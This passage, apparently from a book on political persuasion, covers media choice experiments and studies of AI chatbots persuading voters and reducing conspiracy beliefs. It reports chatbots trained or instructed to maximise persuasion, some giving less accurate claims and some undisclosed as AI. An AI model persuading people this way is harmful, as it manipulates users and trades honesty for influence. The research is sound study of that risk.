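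Participants' wish to please researchers is less likely to distort answers to factual questions than reported opinions. A participant who wants to be helpful can claim to disapprove of a politician, but cannot say which fund will run out first without having learned it. Wanting to please might make participants read more carefully, but they would still have to learn the answer. The 17-point gain in knowledge in Barabas and Jerit's survey experiments is therefore mostly real learning. The effects on beliefs, which nearly vanished outside the survey, could reflect the wish to please.

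The Brazilian pilot study gives another reason to doubt that demand effects are the whole explanation. Its interviewers also presented unfavourable information and asked about voting a moment later, but people did not give the expected answer, even though they had much the same reason to do so as with the hypothetical Mayor Carlos. The wish to look respectable probably has more influence when people have nothing to lose by their answer, as with Carlos, than when abandoning their own mayor might mean losing a clinic, a job or a family loyalty. Demand and hypothetical choice would then reinforce each other, and a researcher could not measure one and subtract it to obtain the other.

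Voters' other answers in Pernambuco fit this explanation. After the election, interviewers asked whether mayors with rejected accounts should have the right to run again. Even among people who had learned of their own mayor's rejected accounts and voted for them anyway, 83 per cent said no. Boas and colleagues conclude that vignettes measure norms, or people's views of how one ought to act, while field experiments measure what people do. On this reading, the 44 points found with vignettes accurately measure a norm rather than how people vote.

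News can also change voters' attitudes without changing their votes, even if they answer surveys sincerely. Suppose a voter rates her mayor at 8 out of 10 and his opponent at 5. News of the rejected accounts lowers the mayor's rating to 6. A survey would show the two-point drop, but a ballot count would show no change because she still prefers the mayor. The same news would change her vote if she had rated the opponent at 7.

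## What changes when people choose what they see

The interviewers in Pernambuco took their flier to voters and read it out. Most political messages reach people only if they turn to a channel or open an article, and people who do that differ from people who don't. A forced-exposure experiment includes both. Its average effect therefore combines the effect on choosers, who would have picked the message for themselves, with the effect on non-choosers, who would have picked something else. If p is the share of choosers,

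forced-exposure average = p × (effect on choosers) + (1 − p) × (effect on non-choosers)

Outside the experiment, most non-choosers miss the message. If they miss it completely, the second term disappears:

total effect under free choice = p × (effect on choosers)

This formula multiplies reach, p, by the effect among the exposed. It groups people by what they would choose, whereas Zaller's receive-accept formula groups them by political awareness. In the invented cases below, choosers make up 20 per cent of the population.

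| Case | Effect on choosers | Effect on non-choosers | Forced-exposure average | Total under free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers have firm opinions | 2 points | 10 points | 8.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Both groups are alike | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Choosers are looking for guidance | 10 points | 2 points | 3.6 points | 2 points |
| Non-choosers react against the message | 6 points | −1.5 points | 0 points | 1.2 points |

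When the people who would choose to watch a message have firm opinions, the average effect in an experiment is more than four times the effect on them. When they want guidance, the average is only about a third of the effect on them. When the people who would not choose to watch react against the message, the average is zero, even though the message moves those who would watch by 6 points.

### Letting participants change the channel

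The American political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson think that the audience for partisan television news has firm opinions. *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (Arceneaux and Johnson 2012) reports that the four leading partisan talk shows drew about 7.5 million viewers a day during a week in January 2012, even assuming that nobody watched more than one. About 130 million people vote in a national election, so p is below 6 per cent on a given day, though more people would watch at some point during a campaign.

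The viewers were also unusually sure of their opinions. In a 2010 survey by the Pew Research Center, 28 per cent of people who ignored the news gave no opinion on whether President Obama was doing a good job, compared with 3 per cent of viewers of talk shows on the conservative channel Fox News and 2 per cent of those who watched the liberal channel MSNBC. About 80 per cent of both audiences said they enjoyed keeping up with the news "a lot", compared with 5 per cent of those who ignored it.

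Arceneaux and Johnson tested the effect of choice by adding a group to the usual experiment. They assigned some participants to watch a partisan programme that shared their outlook, some to watch one that opposed it, and some to watch entertainment with no political content. The added group had a remote control and could watch as much or as little of each of these programmes as they liked. In one experiment, the political programmes covered the 2010 health care debate, and the researchers then measured how far apart the views of liberals and conservatives were.

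Partisan shows could push opposing partisans further apart when people had to watch them, but Arceneaux writes that the presence of choice "blunted" these effects. He and Johnson had found something similar with uncivil debate programmes. Other researchers had concluded that such programmes make people trust the government less, but Good Authority's *The Importance of Selective Exposure* (2008) quotes their finding that the programmes do not lower confidence in officials, institutions or the media among people who choose to watch them.

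The samples were small. In the pair's studies on health care and taxes, only about 60 and 80 participants, respectively, were in the checks that compared people made to watch news with people made to watch entertainment. The researchers had too few participants to estimate the effects of the conservative and liberal shows separately for liberals and conservatives, so they averaged them. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. Participants also probably watched more politics than they would have at home, because the laboratory offered only a handful of programmes when the average American home had more than 130 channels.

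A smaller effect in the remote-control group could mean that participants switched to entertainment and missed the argument, or that they watched the political show and resisted it. Arceneaux and Johnson recorded what people watched, but they could not determine which explanation was right by comparing those who picked politics with those who picked entertainment, because the two groups had different opinions to begin with.

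### Recovering the effect on each group

The political scientists Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski showed in 2011 that subtraction can solve the problem when there are only two options. The researcher randomly assigns people to three groups: one must see the message, one must see something unrelated, and one chooses between the two. Suppose choosers have firm opinions, as in the first row of the table, and 40 per cent of people support a policy before they hear anything. Support is then 48.4 per cent in the message group, 40 per cent in the unrelated group and 40.4 per cent in the choice group.

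Non-choosers see the unrelated material both in the choice group and in the group that has to see it. Any difference between these groups must therefore come from the choosers:

choice group − unrelated group = p × (effect on choosers), or 0.4 = 0.2 × 2

Choosers, for their part, see the message in both the choice group and the message group, so that difference comes from the non-choosers:

message group − choice group = (1 − p) × (effect on non-choosers), or 8 = 0.8 × 10

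The researcher observes p directly, as the share of the choice group who pick the message, and divides by it, so nobody has to report a preference. The method also works if choosers and non-choosers start with different opinions, because random assignment puts the same mix of people in every group.

This method assumes that a message has the same effect on a person whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. If people read a message more attentively when they have chosen it, the subtraction gives the wrong answer for both groups. The method is also imprecise when few people choose the message. To detect the 0.4-point difference in this example, a researcher would need about 250,000 people in each group.

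With three options, the subtraction no longer works. Suppose the options are Fox News, MSNBC and entertainment, and the researcher wants to know how an MSNBC article affects people who would choose Fox. The group assigned to MSNBC includes some of those people, but it also includes people who would choose entertainment. The researcher cannot tell them apart using the free-choice group's choices, so has to ask about preferences in advance.

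De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the enemy*, ran an online experiment with 7,298 Americans. They first asked everyone whether they would choose Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network as the source of a news article. Participants then answered unrelated questions and did distracting tasks, to reduce the influence of their stated preference on what came next. The researchers then assigned half of them at random to one of the sources and let the other half choose.

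Each participant read one article. The Fox and MSNBC articles were almost identical, except that the Fox articles opposed legalising marijuana and the MSNBC ones supported it. The Food Network articles were about grocery shopping. Everyone then answered ten questions about marijuana and drugs, which the researchers combined into a single scale. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 100, with 100 the most opposed to legalisation, people who had chosen Fox scored 16 points higher than people who had chosen MSNBC. That gap includes both the effect of the articles and the differences in what their readers already thought.

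To separate the two, the researchers took the half of the sample that was given no choice, grouped these participants by stated preference, and compared those assigned to Fox with those assigned to MSNBC within each group.

| Preferred source | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
|---|---|
| Entertainment | 4 points |
| Fox News | 3.5 points |
| MSNBC | 1.8 points (within the range of chance) |

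De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that partisan media are most likely to persuade people who prefer entertainment. These people moved in the expected direction on all ten questions, but the effect on them was half a point larger than the effect on Fox readers, which is far too small a gap to establish a difference.

The true difference could be larger. When the researchers let people choose, between 16 and 19 per cent picked a source other than the one they had named earlier. Sorting people by what they say therefore puts some of them in the wrong group, and random sorting errors make the groups look more alike than they are. Non-random errors could be more serious. If the people who name a source differ by as little as 2 points on the opinion scale from those who choose it, the effect on people who prefer entertainment could be zero. After allowing for sampling error, a difference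 of 1 point is enough. The researchers call the findings robust to "reasonable – but not large" violations of their assumption.

In a later experiment, *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues used records of behaviour instead of stated preferences. They recruited 3,513 American adults, nearly all of whom let a company track their web browsing for the month before the study. The articles were about charter schools and school vouchers. Among the third of participants who read the least news (less than 7 per cent of their page visits), Fox articles moved opinion to the right and MSNBC articles moved it to the left. Effects on heavier news readers were smaller and could have been due to chance.

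The results differed in other respects depending on whether people were grouped by the survey question or by their browsing records. People seemed slightly more open to the opposing channel than to their own when they were grouped by stated preference. But when they were grouped by the political slant of the sites they visited, the other side hardly persuaded those with one-sided habits, and whatever persuasion occurred came mostly from their own side. Many of these contrasts are statistically weak, since only 1,757 people were in the assigned half and the researchers divided them several ways. Still, in both experiments political news could persuade people who tend to avoid it, and the second experiment doesn't depend on people describing their habits accurately.

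### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

All of these experiments exposed people briefly and measured their opinions immediately. *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) reports a longer field experiment, in which regular Fox News viewers were paid to watch its rival CNN at home for a month.

According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), the researchers recruited registered voters who watched at least 500 minutes of Fox a month and less than 30 minutes of CNN. In the final sample, 92 per cent called themselves Republicans. Fortune (2022) reports that the sample had 763 people, who typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers randomly assigned more than 300 of them to a group that was offered 15 dollars an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September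 2020, two months before a presidential election. This group took regular quizzes to check that they were paying attention, and watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

PolitiFact reports that after four weeks the paid viewers knew more about Donald Trump's positions, believed less misinformation about Joe Biden and had changed their views on some issues. They also judged Trump and other Republican politicians more critically than the control group did. They did not become liberals, and Broockman described viewers who still liked Trump but had begun to think he could be handling the pandemic better.

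Broockman and Kalla explain these changes by what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot writes in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that networks choose which information to report according to whether it helps their side. A regular Fox viewer could therefore reach the autumn of 2020 without having heard much of what CNN reported every day. People who avoid a channel have had little pretreatment, or earlier contact with its content, so they may have more to learn from it and can remain persuadable.

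When the payments to watch CNN stopped, most of the viewers went back to their old habits and the effects largely faded. The experiment cannot show whether the new opinions would have faded anyway or whether Fox changed them back. Partisan media have power partly because their consumers "don't want to watch alternatives", as Broockman told Poynter (2022).

The experiment measured CNN's effect almost entirely on non-choosers, because its participants had hardly watched the channel before. Without the payments, their p was close to zero, and so was CNN's effect on them. The result also depends on the quizzes, which gave paid viewers a reason to prepare that ordinary viewers don't have. The researchers did not tell participants to give up Fox, and Truth or Fiction notes that some recorded it to watch later. A complete switch from Fox to CNN might have had a larger effect.

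### A smaller audience or a weaker message

Choice can reduce a message's total effect by shrinking its audience or by making it less effective on those who still see it. Two messages might each move opinion by 8.4 points under forced exposure but by only 0.4 points in ordinary life. The first, shown in the first row of the table, is never seen by 80 per cent of people. Everybody sees the second at home, but it barely affects them, perhaps because they are cooking or talking while it is on. A campaign can increase the first message's effect by showing it to people who don't choose to see it, and each additional 1 per cent of the population reached this way adds a tenth of a point. More airtime for the second message would be largely wasted because everybody has already seen it.

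The experiments mostly suggest that choice limits persuasion by shrinking a message's audience. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found that people who had chosen a source held about the same opinions afterwards as people who had named it as their preference and were then assigned to it, as one would expect if choosing a message doesn't change its effect. The experiment with CNN showed that a message almost no one in a group would choose on their own could still influence the group's members once they watched it.

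The absence of non-choosers matters even if they are no easier to persuade than choosers. In the marijuana experiment, about 30 per cent of people chose entertainment. With effects as similar as those in the table above, they account for roughly 38 per cent of the forced-exposure average. But only one of the three options was entertainment. When the researchers offered several entertainment options in a trial run, so many people chose them that the full study would have needed a larger sample than the researchers could afford. If 90 per cent of people preferred entertainment and the effects stayed the same, about 93 per cent of the average would come from people who wouldn't read the article at home. Similarly, a persuasive chatbot can't persuade people who never open it, however well it argues.

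Arceneaux interprets his own experiments differently. He and Johnson see television viewers as active both in choosing programmes and in rejecting what they hear, and Arceneaux writes that making people watch opposing news hardens their political views. If that is generally true, non-choosers react against the message, as in the last row of the first table, and choice helps the persuader by keeping the message away from them. But the CNN result would then be hard to explain, because committed Republicans in the middle of an election campaign should have been among the people most likely to harden their views.

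The kind of programme may explain some of the disagreement. Opponents are likely to argue back against opinionated talk shows, while the marijuana articles were mild in tone and covered an issue on which the parties were not far apart. CNN viewers also learned about events they had not heard of. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found largely similar patterns on three other issues, and their samples were far larger than those in the television experiments. Some hosts may harden the views of some audiences, but the larger experiments give little reason to expect opposing news to do so in general.

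### Exposure by accident

The formula for free choice assumes that people who don't choose a message never encounter it, which is too strict. A person who would never turn on a political talk show may see a clip on social media, overhear the show in a waiting room or get a political article from a cousin. Both the marijuana and the education studies cite this incidental exposure as a reason to worry about partisan media, because it can bring the argument to people who have thought little about the subject.

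Let q be the share of non-choosers who meet the message by accident, and k the fraction of the forced-exposure effect that such an encounter produces. Then

total effect = p × (effect on choosers) + (1 − p) × q × k × (effect on non-choosers)

If a tenth of non-choosers come across the message whose choosers have firm opinions, and it has half its experimental effect on them, the second term is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.4 points. That is as much as the message adds among the people who seek it out. Even a little incidental exposure can double the total when the natural audience is small and hard to move. The total is still only 0.8 points, compared with 8.4 under forced exposure.

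Neither experiment measured k. The participants who preferred entertainment read a whole article on a screen with nothing else to look at, whereas someone scrolling past the same article may see only the headline and a photograph. The 4-point difference among these participants in the marijuana experiment is better treated as an upper limit on the effect of one accidental encounter. It is also a difference between two opposing articles. Compared with the grocery article, the Fox article moved these readers by about 1 point and the MSNBC article by about 3.

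People who share articles influence what others see by accident. Wittenberg and colleagues found that participants with one-sided reading habits were most willing to share or discuss articles from their own side, and that heavy news readers preferred to share MSNBC over Fox. The study measured stated intentions, and its sample leaned liberal. The feed of someone who doesn't seek out these articles may therefore contain the ones committed partisans like best, a form of the two-step flow. If one side's supporters share more than the other's, accidental exposure can be one-sided even for a person with no political preference.

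Browsing records suggest that q is small, at least online. Kara-Yakoubian (2021) describes research by Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues, who found that politics and partisan news made up a tiny share of what people consumed and that visits to partisan sites did not increase polarisation. However, browsing records list only the pages people open, so they miss much incidental exposure, such as a headline seen in a feed or a television playing in a bar.

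## What experiments on political persuasion by chatbots measured

People can see a headline in passing, but to discuss politics with a chatbot they have to open it, type messages and read the replies. To measure the effects of such conversations, researchers have run survey experiments in which the message is a conversation. They recruited people, gave them a chatbot to talk to and asked for their opinions straight afterwards.

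The chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to users' messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot of this kind.

### A session from start to finish

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants received a fixed fee and had to pass a short writing test to continue. A consent form told them that they might talk to an AI model. The software then picked a political issue at random for each participant, who answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and wrote a few lines to explain their view.

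Next, the software randomly assigns whether she will talk to a chatbot that argues for one side. The researchers chose the side in advance, so she may already support it. She must stay for two turns and can continue for up to ten. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards she answers the three questions again, explains any change, rates the conversation and reads a debriefing. In one of the experiments, the researchers also asked people for their opinions again a month later.

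The researchers measured the effect by comparing the average final rating of people who had a persuasive conversation with that of a control group who had none. They needed the control group because a participant's answers can drift between two ratings even without persuasion. They used the first rating to make the comparison more precise.

### Opinions on policy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 participants in total, though some people may have been counted more than once. Between them, the participants discussed 707 issues with 19 models, including several of the most advanced as of May 2025. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with that side.

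Part of that difference arises because a person who begins at 95 can rise by only 5 points. For the first round of conversations, the researchers chose ten issues with moderate public support so that answers had room to change. Hovland had listed the same practice among the reasons experiments find larger effects than surveys.

Some participants read a single persuasive message of 200 words instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues put the effect of these messages at 6.1 points when the model GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 points when the newer GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points, which the researchers describe as gains of 41 and 52 per cent. (A gain of 2.9 is closer to 48 per cent of 6.1, so the 41 per cent probably comes from a slightly different pair of estimates.)

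The static message and the conversation differed in the amount of material as well as in format. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, whereas the average conversation took nine, so the conversation's extra effect may come from additional arguments rather than from the exchange itself. The static message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. If three people would read the message for every two who would hold the conversation, both methods would change opinion by about the same total amount. Forced exposure removes this trade-off because the researcher supplies an equally willing audience for both.

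The experiments also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to draw out the listener's views first, or to appeal to their moral values, were less effective than this basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to personal information added less than half a point.

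Additional training for persuasion worked better on some models than on others. In one method, a second model predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the listener's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions.

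### Choosing between candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied the method to elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. *Nature*'s peer review file for the paper, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, gives many details of the design. The American experiment had 2,306 participants (1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents). Before the 2024 presidential election, they marked their preference on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. They also named the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. Each then talked to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump.

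The control for each chatbot was therefore the other chatbot. Let h be the number of points by which the Harris chatbot moves people towards Harris, t the corresponding effect of the Trump chatbot, and b any drift that would have happened anyway. Then, on a scale where higher numbers favour Trump,

change with the Trump chatbot = b + t

change with the Harris chatbot = b − h

difference = t + h

The difference between the two groups' changes removes the drift but gives only the sum of the two chatbots' effects. If the group that talked to the Trump chatbot moves 4 points towards Trump and the other group moves 2 points away from him, the sum is 6. Each chatbot may have moved people by 3 points while everyone drifted 1 point towards Trump, or there may have been no drift and the Trump chatbot was twice as effective as the other. The average effect is 3 points per chatbot in both cases.

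The effect was about 3 points, and about 2 per cent of participants changed their stated vote in the chatbot's direction. The effects were around 10 points in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Stated votes also shifted by roughly 10 percentage points among people who had intended to vote for the other candidate. In all three countries, the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters.

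Lin and colleagues told the referees in one reply that the effects in Canada and Poland were two to three times as large as the American effect, and in another that they were an order of magnitude larger. The first description is closer, since the effects were about 10 points in Canada and Poland and about 3 points in the United States.

The researchers suggest that American voters had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so further facts made less difference. Such earlier exposure is called pretreatment. Their experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs supports this explanation. In the week before the same election, 501 people discussed the measure with a chatbot, and opinion moved by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Americans were therefore hard to persuade about two people they already knew well, as voters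 in Pernambuco were about their mayors, but not unusually hard to persuade in general.

One referee proposed other reasons, including greater polarisation in the United States, the difference between two-party and multi-party politics, and the design of the research. The referee also noted that people may have especially firm opinions on the issue they care about most, which was the topic of many of the conversations. Three elections are too few to separate these explanations, because the countries differ in several of these respects at once.

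The Canadian and Polish experiments also tested why the conversations persuaded people. Chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. In Poland, telling them not to personalise their arguments made no detectable difference. The referee doubted that the first test isolated the effect of facts, because the instructions also banned rationality and critical thinking, which could have made the chatbot worse in other ways.

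In the abstract of *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues describe the effects as larger than those typically seen from video advertisements. In a passage they added for the referees, they write that the effects were not that much larger, particularly in the American race. They also believe that such chatbots could meaningfully influence election results if campaigns used them on a large scale. The experiments measured the effect of one conversation, so that conclusion also depends on how many voters would have one.

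### Expert humans and real money

Large effects in these experiments could come from the chatbots or from the setting in which people meet them. Experiments in which humans hold the same kind of conversation help separate these causes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people recruited through Prolific. The software matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject, which gave them a similar experience without the political argument.

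The human persuaders included 132 ordinary Prolific workers and 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid research time. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most persuasive people in each expert group. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then tried to persuade people again.

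| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | How much larger the AI's effect was |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI models were more persuasive than every group. But people with no training or special preparation (first row) still moved strangers' opinions on public policy by nearly 5 points in typed conversations, and the canvassers moved them by about 7. By contrast, Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact in American general elections is zero. The two results concern different outcomes and countries, and these canvassers raise money rather than votes, so the gap does not measure the effect of the setting. It does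 suggest that any persuader can achieve more with a paid participant who answers minutes later than with a voter choosing a candidate.

The AI's lead over humans, like the rankings of messages in survey experiments, is more likely to carry over to ordinary life than the size of its effect. All the conversations in the experiments were between strangers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a human might still do better with an audience that already knows and trusts them.

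The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about the same length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. The limit cut the AI's text from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350, but its effect fell only from about 14 points to 10. The persuasiveness of the shorter replies matters for audiences less patient than paid participants, although the people in this group still waited a minute and a half for each reply.

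People can say they agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured how much money they donated. After talking to an AI, to one of 18 canvassers or to the neutral chatbot, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more.

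These conversations therefore affected more than answers on an opinion scale. But participants made the decision moments after the appeal, the money was a bonus from the study, and no rival charity appealed for the same money. A vote, or a monthly payment from a bank account, is a more demanding test.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two American experiments with 19,145 Prolific participants. They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page.

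In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that a state charges its residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot, which typically wrote more than 600 words. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by 20.3. The video had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, as the 200-word messages did in Britain.

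The other comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is weaker. The chatbots moved opinion against the increase by 13.6 points, but a technical fault replaced the opposing campaign video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier experiment, which they adjusted to 5.9 to match the new sample. The adjustment nearly doubles the chatbots' lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7. The earlier experiment, which used an older model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

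The effects in this study can't be compared point for point with those in the British experiments, because the scales differ. Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported a policy at all. If 20 people in a group of 100 move from the middle of a five-point scale to "somewhat agree", the share of supporters rises by 20 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same step is worth 25 points for each of those 20 people, so the group's average rises by only 5.

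In the second experiment, every chatbot argued against the opinion the participant had just given. Averaged over issues, the effects ranged from 12 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 19 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instructing the chatbots to supply information, which had worked best in the British experiments, gave no advantage overall. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. How much facts help therefore seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on what it omits to include them.

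### How much of the effect lasted

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month after one set of conversations with GPT-4o, and 42 per cent after another. In the American election experiment, about 34 per cent of the effect remained after 41 days, so an effect of 3 points on the day of the conversation had fallen to about 1 point.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted the participants from their opinion experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the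 AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Most of the opinion change seems to fade early, while a small part lasts. If the effect shrank at a constant rate, to 40 per cent of its size each month, only 1 per cent would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The ten-month follow-up found about 15 per cent, and even the low end of its margin of error, 0.4 points, is 3 per cent of the original effect. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models.

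Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that lasted were real changes of opinion. It doesn't settle whether the other 11 points were, because real changes can fade, and answers given to please a researcher would also disappear.

### Who agrees to talk, and who stays

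The four studies differ in their controls, their subjects and the length of their follow-up, but they have several conditions in common.

| | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did researchers assign exposure? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did the control group get? | No persuasive conversation | A chatbot for the other candidate | A neutral chat | An unrelated video or blank page |
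| Could people leave the conversation early? | Yes, after two turns | Not stated; design had three rounds | Yes, after two turns | Not stated; median of seven turns |
| Did researchers pay them? | Yes, a fixed fee | Recruited from online survey panels | Yes, about £12 an hour | Recruited through Prolific, which pays participants |
| Was an opponent present? | No | No | No | No |
| Did people know it was an AI? | The consent form said it might be | Yes | No | Not stated |
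| When did researchers measure opinion? | At once; some people again after a month | At once; Americans again after 41 days | At once; again after 5 to 10 months | At once |
| Did they measure behaviour? | No | No, only stated votes | Yes, donations from a £1 bonus | No |

Agreement among the studies is good evidence that chatbots can persuade people under these conditions, but weaker evidence about other conditions. For example, no participant heard a chatbot and an opponent argue with each other. Even in the election experiments, where two chatbots took opposite sides, each person talked to only one of them.

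Disclosure varied more. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This gave them a reason to be on guard, which someone asking an apparently neutral chatbot about a candidate would not have. This may have made persuasion harder in the experiments than in ordinary life.

One of *Nature*'s referees wrote that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, especially on a survey platform where they expect to complete a task. Lin and colleagues agreed that this was important and added a passage saying that campaigns would find it hard to get voters to talk to a chatbot, particularly supporters of the other side, who had responded most to persuasion. They also wrote that people who join survey panels and choose studies involving AI may be easier to persuade than people who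 don't.

The persuasive effects were larger among participants who trusted AI and smaller among those more involved in politics. The experimental average may therefore understate the effect on people who would open a political chatbot at home if most of them trust AI, or overstate it if most of them follow politics closely.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues let participants leave after two turns and still collect the fixed fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns. The researchers infer that people found it engaging to discuss politics with an AI. The later experiments had the same rule, and the median conversation about policy lasted six turns and 14 minutes. These results suggest that participants didn't stay only because the researchers required it.

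But participants chose whether to continue only after they had accepted paid work, passed a writing test and started talking. If they stopped, they had to go on to the rest of the questionnaire, whereas at home they might turn to a film or a message from a friend. When Arceneaux and Johnson let television viewers choose entertainment instead, political programmes had a smaller effect. Some participants may also have worried that a very short conversation would look careless. The averages do not show how many people left at the first opportunity.

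Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say it is unclear whether people will sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. To find out, researchers would have to offer the chatbot to unpaid people who have other things to do, and measure how many start a conversation and how long they stay.

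## Dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs

More than half of the change that chatbots produce in policy opinions disappears within about a month. Conversations about conspiracy theories seem to have longer-lasting effects, and they change beliefs that many psychologists considered nearly immune to argument. One common view is that people hold these beliefs because they meet a psychological need or signal loyalty to a group, so evidence should make little difference.

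### The original experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that the evidence shown to participants in earlier studies had been too weak and too general. They asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain what had convinced them. A language model condensed the answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

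Participants in the treatment group then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The software passed their reasons to the model, which replied with evidence against those reasons and other explanations. Participants answered, and the exchange continued for three rounds. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. Both groups then rated the same statement again.

The dialogues reduced belief by about 20 per cent, so someone who began at 80 would typically have ended near 64. That is a large effect for a short conversation, but 64 is still on the believing side of the scale, as Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He thinks the longings that led people to the theory remain, and compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves the eater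 hungry.

Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) reports that participants became more willing to unfollow or challenge people who promote such theories, though these were stated intentions rather than actions. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

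In the first of their two experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after about ten days and after two months. The effect was still there at two months.

Some of the published numbers were wrong. *Science* issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* after the researchers reported two problems. The screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and a merging error had put stray rows into the public data. The paper had counted 2,190 believers. In the corrected data, which the researchers deposited in September 2026, 2,094 people pass the screening, and 2,044 of them have ratings from both before and after the conversation. The reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and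 his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

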